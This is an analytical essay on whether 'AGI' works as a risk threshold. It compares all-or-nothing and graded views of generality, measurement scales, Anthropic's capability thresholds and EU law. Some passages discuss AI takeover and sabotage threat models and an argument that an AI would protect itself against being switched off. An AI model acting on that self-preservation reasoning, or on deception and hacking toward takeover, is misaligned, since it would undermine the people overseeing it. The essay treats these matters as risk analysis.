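Another critic agreed that universality is binary but expected the underlying abilities to improve fairly smoothly, without a sudden jump when a system becomes universal. Ruthenis replied that a system needs outside correction, such as trial and error, until it becomes universal, after which it can keep building on its own ideas. The critic accepted that this could create a feedback loop but noted that others already exist, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI. Ruthenis thought the new loop would be faster because existing data may contain the answers to many scientific questions, so a powerful enough reasoner wouldn't have to wait for experiments. That may be true, but the ability to extract answers from existing data also comes in degrees.

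A different commenter compared general intelligence to an infinite series in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a number *r*. If the first term is 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is between 0 and 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8 and 10 when *r* is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when *r* reaches 1. A smooth change in *r* therefore produces an all-or-nothing difference between a finite total and an infinite one.

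But this difference appears only when the sum has infinitely many terms. With ten terms, the total is about 6.5 when *r* is 0.9, exactly 10 when it is 1, and about 15.9 when it is 1.1. The total rises smoothly as *r* increases, with no jump at 1.

Real minds and computers never have unlimited time or memory. Strictly speaking, no physical computer is even Turing-complete, since its memory is finite. Two systems may both be able to solve a problem in principle, though one needs a second and the other longer than the age of the universe. A system that isn't universal may outperform both at the one task it was designed for. Universality in principle therefore implies almost nothing about what a system can do in a realistic amount of time.

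Ruthenis relies on this point when he discusses language models. He says that being general "in the limit" doesn't mean reaching generality with finite time and data, and that even a random proof generator could prove anything if it ran for long enough. But when he discusses people, he treats their limited memory as a minor detail. If we assume unlimited paper and patience for humans, we should assume unlimited data and computing power for language models. If we assume neither, both can reason only so far, and they differ only in how far. His best answer is that bundling details into simpler ideas makes people efficient as well as universal. That is a real advantage, but efficiency comes in degrees.

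### The view that language models have already crossed the line

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, also divide systems into narrow and general. They compared language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike the special-purpose machines before it, it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. Later computers were much better but no more general. In the same way, a language model could be general and still perform badly at many tasks.

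The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, makes a similar point. Earlier landmark systems, such as the Go player AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, each had a particular purpose. Training on language at a large enough scale produced something much broader, though Sloan thinks nobody will ever know exactly when this happened. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that AI has reached human level.

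Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that language models brought a large and fairly sudden increase in breadth. But Ruthenis can reply that a model can discuss every subject because it was trained on text about every subject, and that it may still fail on a new kind of problem. Although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see a real break between narrow and general systems, they don't treat general intelligence as a simple yes or no, and they recommend a scorecard with several dimensions.

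If language models did become general reasoners by 2023, that milestone was a poor warning of the risks that followed. OpenAI didn't judge that a model had reached its "critical" level of cybersecurity ability until Astra, in 2026, and most of the improvement that mattered for that risk came after models had supposedly become general reasoners.

### What would count against the all-or-nothing view

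One commenter suggested that doing science is the best evidence that humans reason generally, so it should be possible to find similar evidence in machines before they become dangerous. Ruthenis worried that a model could make small discoveries by combining known ideas, while large ones might require a system that was already dangerous. He proposed an intermediate test, in which researchers would train a model on an obscure branch of mathematics only up to a certain date, then guide it through the later discoveries. Each step would be small, but together they would go so far beyond the model's training that it could complete them only by reusing ideas it had formed along the way.

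Researchers could run this test on successive generations of models. If general reasoning is all or nothing, models should keep getting stuck early until one can continue almost indefinitely. If one generation managed three steps, the next ten, and the one after that thirty, the graded view would be much more plausible. A jump in a single score, like the one on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in 2026, is weaker evidence for a new mechanism, because a smoothly improving ability can also produce a jump when it passes the level a test requires.

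Ruthenis has also made a prediction that is easier to check. If language models ever acquire general reasoning, he expects them to abruptly stop making a whole class of mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and falling for slightly altered versions of familiar riddles. Developers fix particular examples, but he says new ones keep turning up. It would count against his prediction if each new generation of models failed slightly fewer of a fresh set of riddles, until they did as well as people.

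He could still say that a hidden mechanism formed suddenly and then gained control gradually. To rule that out, researchers would have to look inside the models and find only more and better versions of the same routines.

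## The case that general reasoning comes in degrees

On the graded view, a system can handle some kinds of unfamiliar problem but not others. This partial generalisation could be enough to do great good or harm long before a system can generalise to everything. Suppose an AI can adapt its hacking skills to software it has never seen, but can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar legal system. It could break into a hospital's network even though its reasoning isn't fully general. Anyone who waits for full generality before preparing would then prepare too late, as would someone who waits for AI to match people at everything.

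Current AI looks partial in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from February, describes leading systems that match or beat experts on graduate-level science questions but struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. They also do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. Ruthenis could say that a large store of learned patterns would behave the same way, so the unevenness doesn't settle whether the models reason generally. But it does show that a system can be useful for a very wide range of tasks while getting gradually worse as tasks become less familiar.

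General reasoning also seems to consist of abilities that vary in degree. A general reasoner has to draw conclusions from premises, generalise from examples and find good explanations for what it observes. It has to do this in any subject, without too many mistakes, while keeping its picture of the problem consistent. This leaves open how many mistakes are too many and how consistent the picture has to be. People make plenty of errors and get by partly because they can often tell when they are more likely to be right.

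### Are people fully general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, rejects the all-or-nothing view's treatment of humans as complete general reasoners. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that human intelligence "is not general at all" and that evolution specialised it for survival. If it were general, he argues, a $30 gadget couldn't beat people at chess. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines but which people routinely get wrong.

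These examples show that people are slow and error-prone at some tasks, not that they can't learn them. Anyone can learn chess, and anyone patient can do a long sum on paper. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he thinks the brain could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He makes the same claim for the large AI models that companies now build, so his defence of human generality doesn't separate people from AI.

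People might also lack some kinds of generalisation without noticing. A colour-blind man can discover what he is missing because other people sort fruit by a difference he can't see. Humanity as a whole has had no such comparison. AI might begin to provide one if it reliably predicted things in which people could find no pattern, even after seeing the answers. LeCun hopes for models that predict the behaviour of whole cells, which he thinks may be too complex for one person to understand. Even if such a model succeeded, it would be hard to tell whether the problem was of a kind that human minds can't handle or just too big for them.

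This doubt is speculative, and the graded view doesn't depend on it. But if people do lack some kinds of generalisation, their effect on the world is the best evidence that partial generalisation is enough to transform it.

### Four ways to be more general

"More general" can mean at least four things, and a system can improve in one without improving in the others. The most obvious is the number of domains a system covers. A Go program covers one, while a chatbot that translates, gives advice and writes code covers several.

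Systems also differ in how far a problem can depart from their training data before performance collapses. Two systems might both cover medicine and law, but one might fail whenever a question has an unusual form. LeCun criticizes language models for this kind of failure. He argues that developers can train them on common questions, but there is always a long tail of others, and a model that seemed smart can look stupid because it never saw a particular version of a question. This can happen even within what sounds like a single skill. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an argument that AI trained for spatial tasks at one scale, such as stitching a wound, will fail at another, such as planning a city.

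Systems also differ in how hard a problem they can solve. A system might solve easy problems in every field but no hard ones. Finally, systems differ in how much experience they need to learn something new, which François Chollet made the basis of his measure of intelligence.

Chen and colleagues, who believe AI has reached human level, argue that how quickly someone learns doesn't matter, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is just as good as one who took one. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* replied that babies learn language from so little data that they must be recognising patterns in a way language models don't. Chen and colleagues are right about chess, but if a new game came out next week, the faster learner would have a large advantage, and general reasoning is supposed to help with unfamiliar problems like that.

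When each of two systems is ahead on some of the four dimensions, there may be no answer to which is more general. This complicates the graded view, but the dimensions also offer a way to test it. If a single mechanism produced general reasoning, all four should improve sharply when that mechanism began to govern a system's reasoning. If they improve at different times and rates, that would be evidence for separate abilities that grow by degrees.

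### Scales that count domains

The best-known scale, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), has five levels of performance. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who already have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are fluent in English.

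Generality gets much less detail. Morris and colleagues define it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, from one task to all of them. Yet their table has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". They classify AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging and general. A system that had mastered eight fields out of twenty would have no obvious place in the table. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", for complex tasks across several domains.

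Morris and colleagues admit that this side of the scale is unfinished. They leave open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because "broad but imperfect generality is impactful", as individual people show. Their two columns therefore divide something that comes in degrees, at a cut-off they have not yet chosen.

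In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose a scale of generality with five levels above zero and rate four systems on it.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
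| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in all domains | |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the levels to help regulators. They think a highly specialised agent can cause serious trouble in its own field but is unlikely to disrupt many sectors at once, whereas a general one can spread risks from one sector to another. A regulator might therefore leave a G.1 system to the authorities in its own industry but want broader rules for a G.4 system.

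The scale is still coarse where it matters most. G.3 covers everything from a handful of domains to about half of them, so ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same rating even though Claude could use a browser and carry out much longer tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences under other headings, such as autonomy. The top two levels also refer to human cognitive tasks, which brings back the comparison with people. Apart from the remark about transfer at G.1, the levels provide little information about how a system handles problems unlike those in its training.

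Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single level with a profile. The profile would show what percentage of a sample of adults a system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. This would make partial abilities easy to see, because a system could be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. But readers would still have to choose a threshold.

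### Measuring generality by difficulty

A deeper problem with counting domains is that someone has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, illustrate this with two agents that both average 62.5% across six tasks. One scores about the same on every task, while the other fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. But when the questions are sorted by subject, the first agent gets everything in one subject wrong, while the second fails only the hardest questions. Any measure that rewards even scores across domains, as Fourati's does, depends on where someone draws the boundaries.

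Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid domains altogether. They call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. To measure this, they plot the agent's success rate, ψ(*h*), against task difficulty, *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

They then calculate a second quantity, which is larger when the agent's successes are on harder tasks:

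*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

These two numbers give the spread, which is low when the agent's successes are packed together at the easy end. Generality is its reciprocal:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/*S*

Suppose agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Its capability is 5 and *M* is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25), or 0, and its generality is infinite. Agent B solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 10. Its capability is also 5, but *M* is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25), or 5, and its generality is 0.2. A third agent, C, fails every task up to difficulty 5 and solves every task between 5 and 10.

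| Agent | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all tasks up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| B: half the tasks up to 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C: only tasks from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to 1, which makes tests comparable. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1. An agent scores above 0 if it tends to succeed more on easier tasks than on harder ones.

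An agent that solved every trivial task and nothing harder would have infinite generality. Generality measured this way is therefore useless as a threshold unless it is combined with capability.

The less general of two equally capable agents can be the more dangerous one. Suppose a dangerous task has a difficulty of 8. A, the more general agent, can't do it, but B has a 50% chance. If B's failures are random and it can check its own work, five attempts raise the chance to 97%. If B fails because it can't do half of all subjects, more attempts won't help, but the dangerous task may be in the half it can do. A's advantage is that it is predictable. If it solves one task, it can solve every easier one, so testers could learn its limits from a fairly small sample.

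### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to several existing tests. In one, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, and their average generality on the rescaled measure was 0.31. About 13% scored below 0, which means they did relatively worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

Puzzles that ask for a missing letter in a series showed the clearest contrast between people and machines. Two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most of the 48 people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed easy ones that didn't. Among the people, generality averaged 0.45 and rose somewhat with capability.

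In a test of recognising distorted images, people were more capable and more general than macaques and six neural networks. People and monkeys always got more than 60% right on the easiest images, but none of the networks did. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells showed very little generality, because their success hardly depended on the number of smells. In another test, though, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

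These results show that generality can vary by degree and separately from capability. But each test covers one kind of problem, so calling an agent "general" at mazes means only that it performs consistently across mazes. AGI requires consistency across very different kinds of task. The machines in the study were also all older than today's language models.

The results also depend on how one measures difficulty. In a comparison of 419 programs that identify iris flowers, switching from one reasonable measure of difficulty to another changed which program came out as the most general. Putting a mathematical proof, a legal argument and a diagnosis on one scale would be much harder. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) attempts something like this by rating questions for the demands they make on general abilities. The ratings don't depend on which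 systems take the test, and they predict success well even on new tasks and benchmarks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also suggest why generality might grow without any special mechanism. If an agent has limited resources and faces many equally likely, equally rewarding tasks, it succeeds most often by handling the easy tasks of every kind before the hard tasks of any one kind. Evolution could therefore favour gradual increases in broad competence. But the argument depends on equal rewards. A company may earn far more from one very hard task, such as designing a drug, than from a thousand easy ones, which makes specialising more profitable.

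### Could a scale miss a change in mechanism?

None of these scales measures what goes on inside a system. Morris and colleagues deliberately grade what a system can do, not how it does it, and so do Burnell and colleagues. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their measure doesn't replace the idea of a broad mental capacity that affects performance on many tasks. Someone who thinks general reasoning is all-or-nothing could therefore accept every score and still believe that something inside the system had changed abruptly.

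Multiplication shows how this could happen. A child who memorises products one by one gets steadily better at a test of the times tables. When she learns long multiplication, her score may hardly change, because she already knew most of the answers. But she can now multiply numbers of any length, which the test doesn't measure.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment at Daily Nous. Like Ruthenis with his infinite flowchart, he argues that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. If two systems can give identical answers while only one of them reasons, then scoring their outcomes can't measure how much each one reasons.

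This is a strong argument about what intelligence is, but a threshold is meant to warn of outcomes, however a system produces them. A change in mechanism that matters should also change some outcome. For example, the child's new skill would be obvious on a test with longer numbers. This suggests that evaluators should include problems far from anything in a system's training, because adding more familiar domains would be like testing the child on more times tables.

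The reply is weaker for forecasting, because if the mechanism has changed, past scores may be a poor guide to next year's. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that progress between levels may be uneven and that learning to acquire new skills could speed it up. Ruthenis fears that existing safety methods might also stop working. So even people who accept the graded view have reason to study how the models work internally.

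They also have to decide where on the scale to act. Chen and colleagues say that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", although there are clear cases on either side, such as people and pocket calculators. Shane Legg, who helped write both of Google DeepMind's frameworks, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. A government that prepared only for full AGI could therefore be years late in preparing for what minimal AGI can do.

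## The case for giving up a single threshold

Governments and companies could watch for the particular abilities that worry them instead of choosing a point on a scale of general intelligence. One argument for this is that different outcomes depend on different abilities, so no single threshold can serve as a warning for all of them. A separate argument is that general intelligence doesn't exist, which would make AGI an odd choice of threshold. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

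*When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins by objecting that the word "intelligence" makes people think of consciousness or skill at mathematics, when skill at manipulating people may be more dangerous. The essay adds that the word invites the objection that machines have no "real understanding", though that wouldn't matter to anyone they harmed.

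The essay keeps more of the single-threshold idea than its title suggests. It still defines the systems it warns about by their *general* capabilities, and it predicts that planning, research and deception will improve together as models grow. The stronger case against a single threshold comes from considering each feared or hoped-for outcome separately.

### Five outcomes and what they require

The table shows whether each threshold is necessary or sufficient for five such outcomes.

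| Outcome | Human level | General reasoning | What to watch instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster research | Not necessary, and perhaps not sufficient | Perhaps not necessary, and perhaps not sufficient | The pace of research and how much AI adds to it |
| An AI takeover | Not necessary, and not sufficient alone | Perhaps necessary for success, but not sufficient | Hacking, deception and access to important systems |
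| An AI with its own goals | Neither | Neither | Lasting memory, long-term planning and pursuit of unassigned aims |
| Economic transformation | Not necessary, but nearly sufficient if AI is cheap | Not necessary, and not sufficient alone | The share of paid work AI can do more cheaply |
| Moral status | Neither, as far as anyone knows | Neither, as far as anyone knows | Evidence of consciousness or suffering |

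AI may be able to speed up research dramatically without having every skill a researcher has, though many people expect this to happen only when AI can replace researchers entirely. Good scientists can sense which ideas are worth pursuing, for example, but a machine without that sense might try every promising idea and sort through the results. Any step that still needed a person would eventually limit the pace of research. Even so, partial automation might speed up the work enough to make full automation possible, so the point to watch for is when partial automation starts to have that effect.

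People who link takeover to human-level AI often assume that such an AI would quickly improve itself far beyond human level. Without that assumption, human-level ability looks insufficient for takeover, since no ordinary person could seize control of the world, though a million coordinated copies of one might. It also looks unnecessary, because an AI that could carry out cyberattacks on its own could threaten or bargain with people even if it couldn't do most human jobs.

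Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow systems could help someone build a new biological weapon, but it accepts that the risk of losing control of AI depends on AGI. That is plausible, because people would resist a takeover and change their tactics, and a system that couldn't handle surprises would probably fail. But it might still do enormous damage in the attempt, and a system that generalised only partly might succeed if it could handle the kinds of surprises it met.

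A fairly short argument could lead an AI to protect itself, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off. Acting on that argument may depend less on cleverness than on remembering things from one session to the next, and developers can supply that memory through the harness, the software around a model. An AI might therefore begin to pursue lasting goals without any change in the model. A brilliant reasoner, however, might have no goals of its own. LeCun makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*: "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate."

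Human-level AI works best as a threshold for economic change, but an AI that could do only 80% of jobs, or all office work and no physical work, would also be very disruptive. Transformer points out that AI's language skills have already upended the job market for translators.

A list of capabilities is no better than the other two thresholds for judging moral status. Language models learn from human writing, so they can imitate signs of suffering whether or not they suffer, and a more capable model may just imitate them better.

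### Does general intelligence exist?

The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He says in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that most descriptions of AGI are either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem. He accepts the general factor that psychologists find in IQ scores but compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves.

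In correspondence that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Conner makes a similar point by imagining people in the nineteenth century waiting for an "artificial general machine". Machines turned out to be far better than people at moving earth and bending metal and about as good at washing dishes, but people still do most of the work of making clothes, so there was no day when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks. The analogy is weak in one respect, because an excavator can't learn to sew, while an AGI is supposed to be a single system that could learn all these jobs.

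Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They build on the argument by LeCun, one of the four authors, that evolution specialised people for survival, and add that people feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

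They then sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by whether the tasks include all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks people can do, or only the important tasks people can do. They think a good definition must describe something possible, be consistent and let people measure progress.

They reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because it treats the abilities of one specialised species as general. They consider a definition that covers every computable environment impossible to meet with finite resources, a conclusion they support with the no-free-lunch theorems. OpenAI's definition would require testers to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. (Their table lists that definition twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess, so the sorting is somewhat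 loose.)

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to reach SAI first, because training one model on many tasks can make it worse when the tasks compete for its capacity. For example, they doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

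But they allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. From the outside, such a system would be general. A regulator worried about what it could do would have little reason to care that its parts were specialised.

Hassabis has defended human generality partly by pointing out that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but nearly all possible problems are useless, like memorising an endless table of random numbers, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves exclude tasks without "utility" from their definition. Among useful problems, the share people can handle looks much larger, especially with the help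 of writing, mathematics and computers. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post replying to LeCun, also distinguishes being able to do everything from being able to become competent in new domains.

Many researchers already use "general intelligence" to mean learning new things in many domains. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reviews definitions that centre on adapting to a changing environment with limited knowledge and resources, and it finds the same emphasis on learning and transfer across otherwise different traditions. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) ties intelligence to how fast a system adapts and how much energy it uses to do so. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which is about acquiring skills efficiently, but they object to his calling it general and to his using people as the benchmark.

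Much of the dispute is about the term "AGI". An AI that could learn to beat people at every human task would count as AGI in the sense of general reasoning, but would also be well beyond human level. The useful part of the proposal is that it emphasizes learning and doesn't treat human ability as the endpoint.

Speed of learning is still hard to turn into a threshold. Suppose a program needs 5,000 games to master a new board game and can play 1,000 an hour, while a person needs 200 games and plays one an hour. The program masters the game in 5 hours and the person in 200, so the program is 40 times faster. But it needs 25 times as many games, which would be a serious handicap if each game were a medical trial. Someone also has to choose which new skills to test, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

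They offer SAI as a goal for researchers, but using it as a warning would miss some dangerous systems. A system that already knew how to make a pathogen would be dangerous even if it could never learn anything else.

### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

Some AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide on safety measures. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out four. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher one covers AI that could help expert teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19.

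The threshold for sabotage depends partly on how people use the system. An AI with only a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals and deceiving people can cross it if a company relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive assets. As with takeover, access can matter as much as general ability.

Anthropic's remaining threshold is for AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. The February policy set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI's abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) explained in an April update that it meant the rate of improvement. Doubling productivity could speed up progress by much less, since researchers might still have to wait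 for chips.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists two conditions for the July version. Progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The plausible cause must be AI's work rather than extra computing power.

Even a threshold this specific led to disagreement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February case in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Scripps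 News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

That same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it.

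This disagreement is still better than the one about whether Astra is AGI, because the parties were arguing about a rate of progress and its cause, both of which investigators with access to a company's data can estimate. Nobody could investigate Brockman's "AGI era" in the same way, because he didn't specify what would count as one.

A clear threshold doesn't guarantee a strong response, however. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to those recommendations on its own.

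### Generality in European law

GovAI says that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act still tests for generality, though its bar is much lower than AGI. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's preamble suggests that a model should pass if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained to learn from the structure of a large amount of data.

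In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission turned this into a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. But a model above that threshold doesn't count if it only transcribes speech, and a model below it can count if it is general enough.

The Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It links this risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison is with other AI rather than with people. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, though the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose the risk. The Commission can also designate other models,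 and may consider, among other things, how well a model adapts to new, distinct tasks.

European law treats generality as a matter of degree and uses computing power as a proxy for it. That makes the test fairly easy to apply, but a powerful model that only designed proteins might fall outside the general-purpose rules, even if it could help someone make a weapon.

### A contract that depended on AGI

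OpenAI and Microsoft once gave AGI much greater legal weight. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that under their earlier agreement, Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's subsequent technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The idea was that AGI would be too important for one company to own. But the contract didn't clearly define AGI, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's declaration.

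The two companies tried to fix this in 2023 by adding the $100 billion profit definition as a second trigger, and in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they reportedly dropped the AGI trigger. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and the revenue-sharing arrangement to 2030, whatever OpenAI announces. When a reporter asked Brockman in September whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said that the word was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

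There are many commercial reasons to change a contract, so Huxiu doesn't infer a motive from this sequence. The sequence does show how hard AGI is to use as a threshold when a lot of money depends on it. But replacing AGI with a date would make no sense for safety. A date is ideal for ending a licence because both sides know it in advance, while a dangerous model may appear years before or after any date a government picks.

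### What a list might miss

A list of capabilities covers only the dangers someone thought to put on it. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's February policy was specifically about cyberattacks, yet OpenAI had one and slowed Astra's release because of it later that year. Anthropic also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, three months after publishing it. Goldfeder and colleagues object to checklists in general because there is no end to the skills testers might have to check.

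Broader measurements could help catch what a list leaves out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss is measured before the second stage of training, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a model could become much more dangerous without its loss changing. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, which seems wiser than relying on a list or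 a single number.

Another problem is that a general reasoner might cross many thresholds at once. If a single round of training made a model good at biology, hacking and persuasion, separate thresholds would provide no more warning than one for AGI. Anthropic partly anticipates this, noting that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly, so its research threshold can act as an early warning for them. Companies could also retest for every other threshold whenever a model crosses one. The problem is more serious the more closely AI's abilities rise together.

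The public also needs a shorthand, and "AGI" is the one people know. Milan notices that people now routinely call the term poorly specified and then discuss when AGI will arrive. Talking about capabilities can also create misunderstanding. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that such talk leads people to ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. Listeners may assume that developers can leave that ability out, but it may come with others that make a model useful. "AGI" at least conveys that companies are trying to build something that can do almost everything.

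A shorthand might instead refer to AI's effects. Transformer cites Helen Toner's suggestion that people think about "timelines till things get crazy". The phrase is vaguer than any definition of AGI, and nobody could write it into a law, but it directs attention to how AI will affect people's lives. The public can use a shorthand like this while regulators and companies use the detailed thresholds.

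## Whether generalisation can be defined without reference to humans

AGI is a better threshold than human-level AI only if general reasoning can be defined without reference to human abilities. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the usual definitions are circular because they base generality on what humans can do and then present humans as the model of it. Some mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to avoid this by leaving humans out of the definition. They have largely succeeded, but they then need another way to decide which problems count and how much.

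### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter made the most ambitious attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. A maze can be an environment, and so can a chess opponent, with a reward for winning.

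They turn this definition into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

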